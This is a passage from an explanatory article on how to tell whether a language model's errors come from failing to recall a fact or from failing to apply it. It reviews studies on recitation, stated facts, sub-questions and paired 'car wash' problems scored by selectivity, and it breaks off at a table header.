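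SciReas-Pro, a subset of SciReas, is meant to contain problems that require more reasoning even when the facts are available. It consists of 1,260 problems that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with little reasoning and right with more. The researchers examined 80 of the failures and attributed 90% of them to insufficient reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. But more reasoning can also help a model recall facts, as Calderon and colleagues found and as the third KRUX experiment suggests. The models may therefore have needed the extra reasoning to recall facts for some of the problems, and only supplying those facts would show which ones.

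Ying and colleagues provide better evidence of application failures, because they gave the models the concepts and checked that these could lead to a solution. While designing each problem, they required a model to fail all three attempts without the concepts, and to both succeed and fail at least once in three attempts with them. The 24.6% of answers that were still wrong in the main test therefore partly reflect a deliberate choice of difficult problems. A grading model then compared the reasoning of five of the tested models with the concepts they were given. On average, these five had applied only 69% of the concepts.

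A supplied fact may also go unused because its wording has changed. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that save notes from earlier conversations and add the relevant ones to later prompts. In one case, the original text said that a dog called Nacho barks at passersby for four minutes "only when he is perched on the upstairs balcony." GPT-5-mini was asked whether Nacho would start his balcony barking routine if a delivery person was at the gate while he was sitting by the front door downstairs. The correct answer was no, but the model answered "probably" and suggested that he might trot upstairs first.

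Reasoning failures were rare on most of Garg and colleagues' tasks, but they classify this as one because the notes in the prompt named the balcony. However, one note said that Nacho "usually" begins from the balcony, which is weaker than "only", so it is unclear whether the model misused what it had been told. A tester could check by putting the original sentence into the prompt and asking again. If the model answered "no", the note's wording would be the likely cause of the error, while another "probably" would be an application failure.

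## Asking the model to state the fact first

Supplying a fact tells the model what the fact is and that it matters. In the fact-stated-first condition, the model has to state the fact itself before solving the problem. If it then solves a problem it had previously failed, it needed no outside information beyond whatever the instruction revealed.

How much the instruction gives away depends on its wording. For the La Paz pasta question, a tester could add any of these instructions:

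| Procedure | Instruction | Who selects the fact | What a repair suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact request | "First state the temperature at which water boils in La Paz." | The tester | The model can recall the fact when the prompt points to it |
| Open request | "First list the facts that seem relevant." | The model | The model can select and recall the fact when told to look for facts |
| Free reasoning | "Think step by step", or a built-in thinking mode | The model | The model recalled the fact, applied it better, or benefited from extra computation |

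The exact request is close to the sub-question control in the previous section, except that the model must also write down the answer. Because the exact request reveals that altitude matters, it can't show whether the model would have thought of altitude by itself. The open request can show this, at least for a model that has been told to look for relevant facts.

An open request can also lead the model to start reasoning towards an answer. If its list of facts ends with "so the pasta will need longer", it has already applied the fact. The tester should ask for facts only, tell the model not to answer yet, and check the list for conclusions.

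Asking a model to look for relevant facts doesn't guarantee that it will find them. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examined a game-playing model's damaging errors and found that most came after the model had misread evidence in its own tool output. A note stating the missed fact improved the model's next step, but five sentences of advice to check the evidence did not. Those facts were in the prompt, not in memory, but an open request to state the relevant facts depends on the same ability to pick out what matters.

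### Reciting a passage from memory

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used an early version of the open request, having models write a passage from memory before answering. The paper uses the example of the tenth decimal of π. A student has probably never read that it is 5, but may know 3.1415926535 by heart and can recite it and count. Recitation lets a model produce text like the text it trained on, so it mainly addresses direct recall failures.

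The models saw a few example questions paired with suitable passages. For each new question, they wrote 20 passages, answered once from each, and gave the most common answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, accuracy rose from 25.8% with direct answers to 28.7% for PaLM-62B, and from 31.5% to 35.8% for Codex. Some of this gain may come from the vote, which the direct answers didn't have. The comparison on HotpotQA is fairer because step-by-step reasoning also got 20 tries. PaLM-62B scored 20.5% when answering directly, 23.7% with step-by-step reasoning and 26.5% with recitation.

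Passages that contained the answer helped much more than the models' own recitations. Codex scored 49.3% on Natural Questions with these passages, and its recitations produced about a quarter of that gain. For UL2-20B, a weaker model, the share was about an eighth. Many of the facts that recitation didn't supply may have been missing from the models' weights, but the study has no recall check to show how many.

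The models sometimes recited the answer and then got the question wrong. On trivia questions, 41.5% of UL2-20B's passages contained the right answer, but the model answered wrongly after 19% of those. OPT-30B did so after 25% of its passages that contained the answer. A passage can mention the right name for an unrelated reason, so not all of these errors were failures to use a stated fact. In about 12% of all cases, the models answered correctly after a passage that didn't contain the answer.

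### The same conversation or a fresh one

After the model states a fact, the tester can pose the problem in the same conversation or in a new one with the statement copied in. Yu, An and Schubert (2024), in *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, compared the two methods. They wrote 100 questions about which of two objects is less likely to share a material with a third, and tested three models of 14 to 35 billion parameters.

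The study also compared an open request for "specific facts that seem most relevant" with a request for the parts of all three objects and the material of each part. The table shows the models' average accuracy, which was 58.7% without any list.

| Where the model answers the question | Open request | Request for parts and materials |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| Same conversation, with the list repeated in the tester's next message | 64.0% | 63.0% |
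| Fresh conversation, with the list copied in | 67.7% | 69.0% |

Naming the facts made little difference on average, but the effect varied widely between models. In a fresh conversation, Phi-3 scored 8 points lower when the request named particular facts than when it was open, while Command-R scored 8 points higher. With only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the study can't show whether selecting the facts was hard for these models.

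The advantage of a fresh conversation has somewhat better support. On 500 questions from each of three published sets of commonsense and science questions, the open request scored 1.9 to 5.3 points higher in a fresh conversation than in the same one. The researchers conclude that models make better use of information when it comes from the user. However, the fresh conversation also put the question after the list instead of before it, so the order may explain some of the gain. The fresh conversation beat direct answers by only 0.7 to 3.7 points.

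One of the study's sample conversations shows why a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used its list. The question is whether a doorstop or a contact lens is less likely to share a material with a magnifying glass, and the answer key gives the contact lens. Phi-3 listed magnifying glasses as plastic or glass, contact lenses as usually plastic, and doorstops as often rubber, metal, wood or stone. These facts imply that the answer is the doorstop, but in the fresh conversation Phi-3 chose the contact lens, which counted as correct. When the same conversation continued and the list was repeated, Phi-3 followed the list, chose the doorstop and got the question wrong.

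A tester with enough budget should run both set-ups, because they test different things. Staying in the same conversation shows whether the instruction would help an ordinary user. Starting a fresh conversation is like the fact-supplied condition, except that the figure comes from the model instead of the tester. It also removes any stray reasoning or premature answer the model gave with the figure. The tester should copy only the stated fact into the new conversation and include the whole problem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that leaving out a model's earlier replies made little difference to self-contained requests, but follow-up requests benefited from keeping them.

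### Explicit requests and newer models

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried recitation again on two newer small models. They also tried Self-Ask, in which the model writes and answers its own sub-questions. With every method, the model received up to ten related facts, none of which contained the answer. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions and four other sets, three of which need only one fact per question.

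| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step sets | Qwen2.5-7B, other sets | Qwen3-8B, multi-step sets | Qwen3-8B, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.4% | 27.6% | 26.4% | 28.9% |
| Free reasoning | 24.0% | 29.7% | 26.1% | 39.3% |
| Self-Ask | 28.9% | 36.4% | 31.0% | 33.1% |
| Recitation | 28.2% | 38.2% | 30.9% | 37.2% |

On the other sets, Qwen3-8B did slightly better with its built-in thinking mode than with recitation. Qwen2.5-7B, which reasoned only because it was prompted to, gained much less from reasoning. On the multi-step sets, though, both models did better when they had to write out facts or sub-questions.

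Telling a model to reason adds little when it is already reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that turning on reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on trivia questions from 45.2% to 60.1%. Adding "think step-by-step" then raised it only to 61.2%. Adding that phrase for a model in thinking mode therefore hardly changes the test condition, and a few corrected answers may be due to chance.

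The layout of the reasoning may matter more than stating the fact first. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a prompt with a structured description of the situation and task raised accuracy on one question about a car wash from 0% to 85%.

### How free reasoning helps recall

Gekhman and colleagues studied why reasoning helps models even with questions that have no steps to work through. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, about 90% of which need a single fact, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, such as who wrote a given book. Turning reasoning on improved results even when a model had up to 100 tries at each question, and with many tries it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's success rate on SimpleQA-Verified. Reasoning therefore produces correct answers that the model almost never gives without it, rather than only making its most likely answers more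 likely.

The researchers proposed two mechanisms and tested both on Gemini-2.5-Flash. One is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of processing for each piece of text it generates, so generating more text gives it more processing before it answers. Replacing the reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think." raised accuracy on EntityQuestions to 55.4%, from 45.7% with reasoning off. The gain on SimpleQA-Verified was smaller.

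This result might also have occurred because training had made the model better in thinking mode, whatever the text contained. The researchers therefore also tried a single "Let me think." in thinking mode. This did worse than repeating the phrase, so length itself helped. But on SimpleQA-Verified, results improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler of any length did worse than real reasoning.

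The other mechanism is *factual priming*, in which writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The researchers removed any extracted facts that restated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the model's own, then gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. These facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of about the same length, even when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

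In one case, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it gave a wrong name, and when given meaningless text, it named the seventh king. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order. When given that list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth, it still answered correctly. This resembles the example of π, because a model that has written out nine kings only has to continue the list.

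If a model solves a problem only after stating ethanol's boiling point, the improvement could come from the figure, from thinking about ethanol, or from writing a longer answer. To separate these explanations, the tester can run two controls, one in which the model first states an unrelated fact, such as the capital of Bolivia, and one in which it states a related fact that the problem doesn't need, such as ethanol's density. If only stating the boiling point leads to a correct answer, the figure itself probably made the difference.

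Independent evidence also indicates that reasoning restores access to stored facts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* divided questions that Llama models had failed by whether any of 16 attempts with reasoning succeeded. Giving the model the first token of the answer recovered about 60% of the failures that reasoning also recovered, but only 27–34% of the rest. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning mostly recovers encoded facts. Some of the overlap probably reflects easy questions, which almost any help would fix.

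### When the model states a false fact

The facts a model states before answering can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning, across 100 samples per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every stated fact was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

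Hard questions could explain much of this, since they lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy after false facts against its accuracy after true ones, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86 for the two sets. A slope below 1 suggests that false facts lower accuracy. But random error in the accuracy after true facts would also flatten the line, and for some questions that figure may come from as few as ten samples. The average difference in accuracy within questions would be more convincing.

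A wrong answer that follows a false statement of the fact does not prove that the false fact caused the error, because poor recall on one attempt could produce both. A tester can check by editing the statement. If the model wrote that ethanol boils at 100 °C, the tester puts that sentence and the problem into a fresh conversation, then repeats the test with the correct figure, 78 °C. If the answer changes from 40 to the correct 29, the false figure was enough to cause the error.

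### Answering sub-questions in order

When a problem needs several facts, the tester can ask for them in a series of sub-questions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) tried this with questions that need two documents, sometimes in different languages. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the other says she was chief of protocol.

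The researchers first asked Gemma-3-27B the whole question and each sub-question separately. It had answered both sub-questions correctly for up to 18% of the whole questions it got wrong. The share was highest when the questions and documents were all in Chinese. It was 5–11% when the languages were mixed, so mixing languages did not make this kind of failure more common. The model also answered some whole questions correctly despite failing the sub-question about the first document. These made up 33% of its correct answers in the mixed-language tests with Chinese questions.

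Telling the model to think step by step fixed some of the failures in which it had answered both sub-questions correctly. Having it answer the sub-questions in order helped much more. The model answered the first, used that answer in the second, and then saw both questions and answers before giving its final answer. Meng and colleagues report that with this method, its average word-overlap score on these failures rose from 7.16 to 39.77 out of 100, measured against the right answer.

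The facts were in the documents, so this experiment provides little evidence about recall from memory. The researchers also supplied the sub-questions, so the model didn't have to work out the steps. They present the method as a diagnostic tool, since an ordinary user wouldn't have a ready-made list of sub-questions.

A score of 39.77 is still surprisingly low. In the Shirley Temple example, the answer to the second sub-question is also the final answer, so the model only has to repeat it. Supplying the correct answers to both sub-questions produced similar scores. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be incomplete answers or answers in the wrong language. The researchers found both kinds among the model's errors, and both lower a word-overlap score.

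### When stating the facts does not help

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, found that sub-questions helped the strongest models they tested only a little. They gave nine models 1,433 multi-step questions from six existing datasets, with no documents, so the models had to rely on memory. They checked all the sub-questions by hand. The models answered each question directly, then with all its sub-questions in one prompt, and then with each sub-question in a separate conversation that didn't show the original question. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over the six datasets.

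| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with sub-questions in one prompt | Change with separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1% | +11.0 points | +12.1 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.2% | +11.5 points | +11.4 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 points | −3.3 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 points | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 points | −3.7 points |

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already carry out the steps internally. For GPT-5.1, a simpler explanation may be that its reasoning was set to medium effort throughout, so its "direct" answers could include written reasoning and the sub-questions would help less. The prompt with all the sub-questions also included worked examples, and the direct prompt did not, so the gains for the weaker models may not come entirely from stating the facts.

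Sub-questions can also cause errors, because an early mistake carries through to the end. Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly gave the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier* when asked directly. When it answered in steps, it named the wrong artist and then gave that artist's birth date. The direct answer may have been a lucky guess or a shortcut, or the model may have been able to retrieve the right artist only in the context of the full question.

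GPT-5.1's direct answer sometimes differed from the answer it gave when one prompt included all the sub-questions. The sub-questions corrected an error in 15.3% of these cases and introduced one in 17.6%. In the other 67.1%, both answers were wrong. The researchers treat these cases as gaps in the model's knowledge, but without a recall check, they could also be direct recall failures, and some could be application failures. The result shows that sub-questions often fail to repair an error, but it doesn't show that the facts are missing from the weights.

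Disagreement between the two answers is still a useful warning that the direct answer may be wrong. On one set, it flagged 90% of Llama-3.3-70B's wrong direct answers, while asking the model whether it was sure flagged only 37%. The researchers propose that a model should say "I don't know" when its answers disagree. A tester can also use disagreement to find direct answers that need more runs.

### How to read the outcomes

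Suppose a model has passed the recall check for ethanol's boiling point but failed the original problem. The tester now asks it to state the boiling point and then solve the problem.

| Stated boiling point | Final answer | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 78 °C | 29 | An in-problem recall failure, which the request repaired |
| 78 °C | 39 | An application failure, in which the model left out the subtraction |
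| 78 °C | 40 | An application failure, in which the model ignored its own statement |
| 100 °C | 40 | A recall failure that the request did not repair |
| 100 °C | 29 | The model did not rely on its own statement |

A single run isn't enough to support any of these interpretations. Interpreting the repair in the top row also requires the controls for extra text and related facts.

If the model states 78 °C and answers 40, the tester should copy the statement into a fresh conversation. An answer of 29 there would suggest that something else in the original conversation interfered, or that the model gives more weight to text from the user. If the answer is still 40, the model is failing to use a fact given in its prompt, and more help with recall won't fix that.

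If the model states 100 °C, the tester should repeat the direct question with and without the problem in the prompt. If the model gives the right figure only when the problem is absent, it has trouble recalling the figure when the problem is present. If it sometimes gives 100 °C in both cases, the recall check was probably too lenient.

If the request is open, the model may also list true facts about ethanol but leave out the boiling point. The tester should then ask for the boiling point directly. If the model then solves the problem, it could recall the figure but had not selected it. If the model lists the boiling point in response to the open request and solves the problem, it could both recall and select the figure once it was asked for relevant facts.

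When the model states the fact incorrectly but gets the final answer right, it may have corrected itself while solving the problem, or it may have guessed. To check whether the model uses a stated figure at all, the tester can repeat the 90 °C test from the previous section in a new conversation, replacing the figure the model gave with 90 °C.

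## Pairing each problem with one where the fact does not matter

The tests so far mostly examine wrong answers, but a model may reach a right answer without using the fact. To check for this, a tester can pair the problem with a nearly identical one in which the fact makes no difference, and see whether the answer changes.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows why this matters. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich found that 42 of the models said "walk" on the first try. Only five models said "drive" in all ten repeats, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose "drive".

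Some of the models that said "drive" had not considered where the car was. Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In the ten repeats, Sonar made the same argument every time but concluded "walk".

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, found a similar mismatch when testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside an interview-coaching app. With one user profile, six of the model's 20 answers recommended driving, but only two of those six mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Another five answers mentioned this and still did not recommend driving. (A program counted these by matching phrases, so it may have misread a few.)

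Now suppose the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that answered "drive" because the car had to be there should switch to "walk", while a model that is biased toward "drive" will give the same answer again.

The La Paz pasta question has the same weakness. A model that always advises cooking pasta for longer would correctly answer that 10 minutes is not enough, without using the boiling point. Replacing La Paz with Lima, which is on the coast, would reveal this. The ethanol problem needs a pair less, because a model is unlikely to answer 29 by default.

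### Selectivity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, a paper first released in March 2026 and since revised, built a measure from such pairs. They call the unstated requirement a *constraint*, and define *selectivity*, S, as

S = P(constraint-respecting choice when the constraint holds) − P(same choice when it does not).

For the car wash problem, the score is how often the model answers "drive" when the car needs washing, minus how often it answers "drive" when the person only wants a gift card. A model that always answers "drive" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "walk" gets 0 − 0 = 0. A model gets 1 only if it always answers "drive" when the car needs washing and never when the person only wants a gift card.

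On the researchers' main set of pairs, GPT-5.4 made the constraint-respecting choice 92% of the time when the constraint held and 31% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. Its accuracy would be 92% on a test that used only the first kind of problem, but it averaged about 80% over both kinds because it applied a constraint that did not hold (31%) much more often than it missed one that did (8%).

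Going by its most common answer to each version, GPT-5.4 switched correctly in 63 of the 100 pairs. It chose the option that respects the constraint in both versions of 29 pairs, and missed the constraint in the other 8. So for 29 of the 92 constrained problems it got right, it gave the same answer without the constraint.

This does not prove that GPT-5.4 ignored the fact in those 29 cases. It may have recalled that cars must be at the car wash and wrongly applied this to the gift card, which would be an application failure. Its preferences may also differ from people's. Driving to buy a gift card is wasteful but possible, and the "right" answer to such a problem is the one most human raters preferred.

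### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues also measured how much the constraint influences the choice in seven open models, which let a tester read the exact probability of each answer. Their score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to the probability of "drive". Positive scores favor walking, and a score of +2.3 means "walk" is ten times as likely as "drive".

They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared trips to the car wash with trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The models had to answer at once, without written reasoning. The table shows four of the seven.

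| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m | Score for car wash, 10 m | Average shift across distances | Shortest distance at which it favors driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

At 100 meters, six of the seven models preferred walking to the car wash in all six wordings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six. Yet the constraint shifted GPT-OSS-120B's score only a quarter as much as Qwen3-4B's. GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because it had so little preference for walking that a small shift was enough. Whether a model passes one such question is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the fact influences it.

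In every model, the car wash scores fell with distance much as the coffee scores did (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97). The researchers argue that if the constraint determined the choice, the car wash scores would be negative and would not change with distance. They conclude that the constraint only slightly shifts a choice driven by distance.

This seems right for the six models that failed. But requiring a flat line is strict, because a long distance is also a good reason to drive. A model that fully accounts for needing the car at the car wash could still become more confident in driving as the distance grows. From 10 to 200 meters, GPT-OSS-120B favored walking for coffee and driving for the car wash, which is the switch that counts toward selectivity.

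Questions about filling a car's tank and replacing a flat tire gave similar curves. The tire question is weaker evidence because the answer key gives driving to the tire shop as the correct answer, but the paper elsewhere lists driving on a flat tire as an invalid plan.

### CORE-100

Li and colleagues' first question set, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, had 500 prompts, including versions with the constraint removed. Those versions differed in length from the originals by about 10 words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked were similar enough to isolate the constraint. A change in the answer could therefore have come from other changes in the wording.

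CORE-100 is a set of 100 problem pairs in which the two problems differ in a single fact. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" means the object is no longer too heavy to carry. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the better choice in each version, and two auditors had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 made the final set.

Ten models answered each problem seven times by choosing between two labeled options, so a simple program could read the answers.

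| Model | Constraint-respecting choice when it holds | Same choice when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
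| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

(Some rows differ by 0.01 from a subtraction of the rounded figures.)

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so each scored higher on ordinary accuracy than on the paired score. The two measures also ranked the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it came fourth on the paired score because it made the constraint-respecting choice in both versions of 19 pairs.

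Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters. But the 95% confidence intervals for the top four models all include the human figure, so only the other six show good evidence of being less selective than people. The human figure is also somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs.

The models mostly missed constraints of the car wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. On the 16 pairs of this type, they satisfied the constraint 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for the other four types, such as a shop that does not offer the service. GPT-5.4 satisfied it 47% of the time on these pairs and 100% of the time on all the others. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such mistakes.

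Models applied absent constraints about equally often for all five types, at 19–28%. A prompt or training method that fixes one kind of error may therefore have no effect on the other.

### Stating the requirement, or something irrelevant

CORE-100 also includes a fact-supplied condition with a control for the extra text. For the couch, the researchers added either "the couch is far too heavy to carry" or "the couch has a light gray fabric cover". The two clauses have similar length and grammar, so a difference in their effects should come from their content.

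| Model | Accuracy with irrelevant clause | Accuracy with requirement stated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The gains were largest for the models that had missed the most constraints. Adding only the irrelevant clause changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.1 points across the ten models. With the requirement stated, every model got at least 95% of these problems right, so models rarely failed to apply a requirement they had been given.

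The selection objection applies here too, since the clause also shows the model what matters. The phrase "far too heavy to carry" also leaves the model with less of the fact to apply, because it nearly rules out one of the two options.

The researchers added these clauses only to problems where the constraint held, so the gains don't show whether a stated requirement makes a model more selective. A tester can check this by wording the fact so that it is true in both versions of a problem. For example, "A car has to be at the car wash to be washed there" could be added to both the washing question and the gift card question. If the addition also makes the model recommend driving to buy the gift card, it is partly just nudging the model toward driving.

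### Why studies of prompts disagree

Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal (much like an open request for relevant facts), and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of these 12 preregistered comparisons showed a statistically reliable improvement in selectivity, a gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal.

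Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points when the constraint held, but made it apply the constraint 4.9 points more often when it was absent. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. The researchers kept it out of the 12 because it hints at the contrast being tested. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, although accuracy on the constrained problems hardly changed.

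Other studies report much larger gains. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026, a structured prompt raised the score from 0% to 85%. Giving the model details about the user's car instead, including that it was parked in the driveway, raised the score only to 30%.

Jo reported in March that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" in all 100 trials with the same structured prompt. There was no trial of that model without the structure, so the prompt may not have caused this result. When the app's 60-line prompt surrounded the same instructions, the score fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo attributes the drop to style rules that favor giving the answer first. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that the car had to be driven there.

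Neither study included a version in which walking was right, so a prompt that made the model answer "drive" every time would have scored 100%. There is some evidence that the structured prompt did more than push the model toward "drive". Sonnet 4.5 had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of its correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Asking the gift card question as well would have settled the matter with little extra work.

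The same problem affects Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, a study of what they call salience bias, in which prominent details such as distances and prices distract a model from what a task requires. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as planning how many trips it takes to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel. The best of 12 models pointed out the problem and declined to plan the task in only 54.8% of cases. (The researchers had selected requests that fooled strong models, so this isn't an estimate of everyday failure.)

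They then tried three warnings on two of the models, such as an instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions make the task possible. Scores rose by 18 to 31 points. But every request in the set was impossible, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score. A matching request that is possible, with a bucket instead of a funnel, would show whether the warnings help the model tell possible requests from impossible ones or just make it object more often.

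Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies scored. If a study scores only problems where the constraint applies, every shift toward the answer that respects the constraint counts as an improvement. Selectivity also covers the paired problems without the constraint, and subtracts any shift toward that same answer on them.

The starting points also differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0% on the car wash question, while the four models in Li and colleagues' prompt test already got 87–100% of the constrained problems right. But GPT-5.4 could still have gained 8 points, all on problems where an object had to be present, and no instruction raised its score by more than 0.4 points.

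One-sided scoring cannot explain every gain, though. On Li and colleagues' older question set, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share of problems it got right in all ten attempts, both when the constraint held (from 71.8% to 82.4%) and when it was absent (from 58.9% to 70.9%). That looks like a real improvement, but it did not recur on CORE-100. The two sets differ in wording, answer format and grading, and the researchers say they can't attribute the discrepancy to any one of these.

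For Llama 4 Scout on the older set, the same instruction lowered the score on constrained problems from 66.9% to 57.0% but raised it on the others from 28.4% to 58.2%. Its combined score improved, which hid that it had become worse at noticing constraints. A tester should therefore report the score for each half of the pairs as well as any summary score.

### A judge that enforced an absent constraint

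Pairs can also mislead a model that grades the answers, because a tester may give it the same notes for both versions, including the constraint that the problem is meant to test. Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 as the grader, on 480 CORE-100 answers whose correct grades they already knew.

The judge graded all 480 responses correctly when it was given only the question, the right answer and the model's response. When its notes also described the constraint, it still graded the constrained problems correctly, but it marked 95 of 96 right answers as wrong in the version where the constraint did not apply. It applied the constraint even though the question had removed it, which made the models seem to apply absent constraints far more often than they did.

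An error of this kind might explain a result in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a paper by three of the same researchers. They tested similar instructions on ten models using an earlier set of paired problems. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points when the constraint held but fell by roughly 40 points when it did not. On CORE-100, where a program read the choices, the three main instructions changed the rate at which models applied absent constraints by less than 5 points in either direction.

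The earlier result relied on a single judge, Qwen3-32B, to grade free-form answers. The studies also used different models, and a long answer may partly support both options, which a forced choice doesn't allow. Even so, the CORE-100 figures are more trustworthy because they don't depend on a judge. A tester who needs a judge should write separate grading notes for each version and check the judge on some correct answers to the version without the constraint.

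### Did the models have the fact?

None of these studies first checked whether the models know that a car has to be at a car wash to be washed there. They assume that the models would pass this recall check. That is probably a safe assumption for the car wash, but less so for some of the other constraints, such as which services a particular kind of shop offers. Without the check, a model may have missed a constraint because it didn't know the fact, so the misses on CORE-100 do not give a conditional failure rate.

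Three of the studies include something that partly fills the gap:

- In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, each wrong answer led to a follow-up question: "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without the structured prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then corrected itself 95–100% of the time. This suggests that it had the fact, but the question all but gives the answer away.
- Wu and colleagues asked four models to judge the central impossibility of a request by itself, without the surrounding story. The models succeeded in 90–97% of cases. However, the researchers asked only about requests where the model had already noticed the problem and gone along with the task anyway. They did not ask about the requests where it had shown no sign of noticing, which are the ones where it might lack the fact.
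- Li, Krishnan and Padman trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier may have been detecting other differences in wording between the two versions, and even a perfect score would not show that the model could state the fact.

A proper check would require only 1,600 short answers from each model, with one deciding fact for each CORE-100 pair and 16 answers per fact. A yes-or-no question is easy to guess, so each one should be paired with a similar question that has the opposite answer. For example, the tester could ask whether a car has to be at the car wash for someone to wash it there, and whether it has to be there for someone to buy a gift card, and a model that said yes to both would not pass.

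The CORE-100 results date from July 2026, and there appear to be no published results on the car wash question for models released since September. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 are among the newest models with any result. GPT-5.5's answer in an informal poll on Opper's website around June was to walk, while Grok 4.3's answer was to drive because the car had to be there, but one answer from each model is very little evidence.

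The question was shared so widely that it may also be in newer models' training data. A model that has memorized "drive" will pass the original question without taking the car into account, and may fail when the errand is getting a gift card.

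## Reading the model's reasoning to find the error

When a model writes out its reasoning, a person or a second model can read it to find the mistake and label the needed fact as absent, wrong, or present but misused. This takes little extra work because the tester already has the text. But it works only if the text shows what led to the answer and different readers would choose the same label.

### A coding scheme

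Four labels are enough for the ethanol problem:

| Label | Sample reasoning | Answer | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
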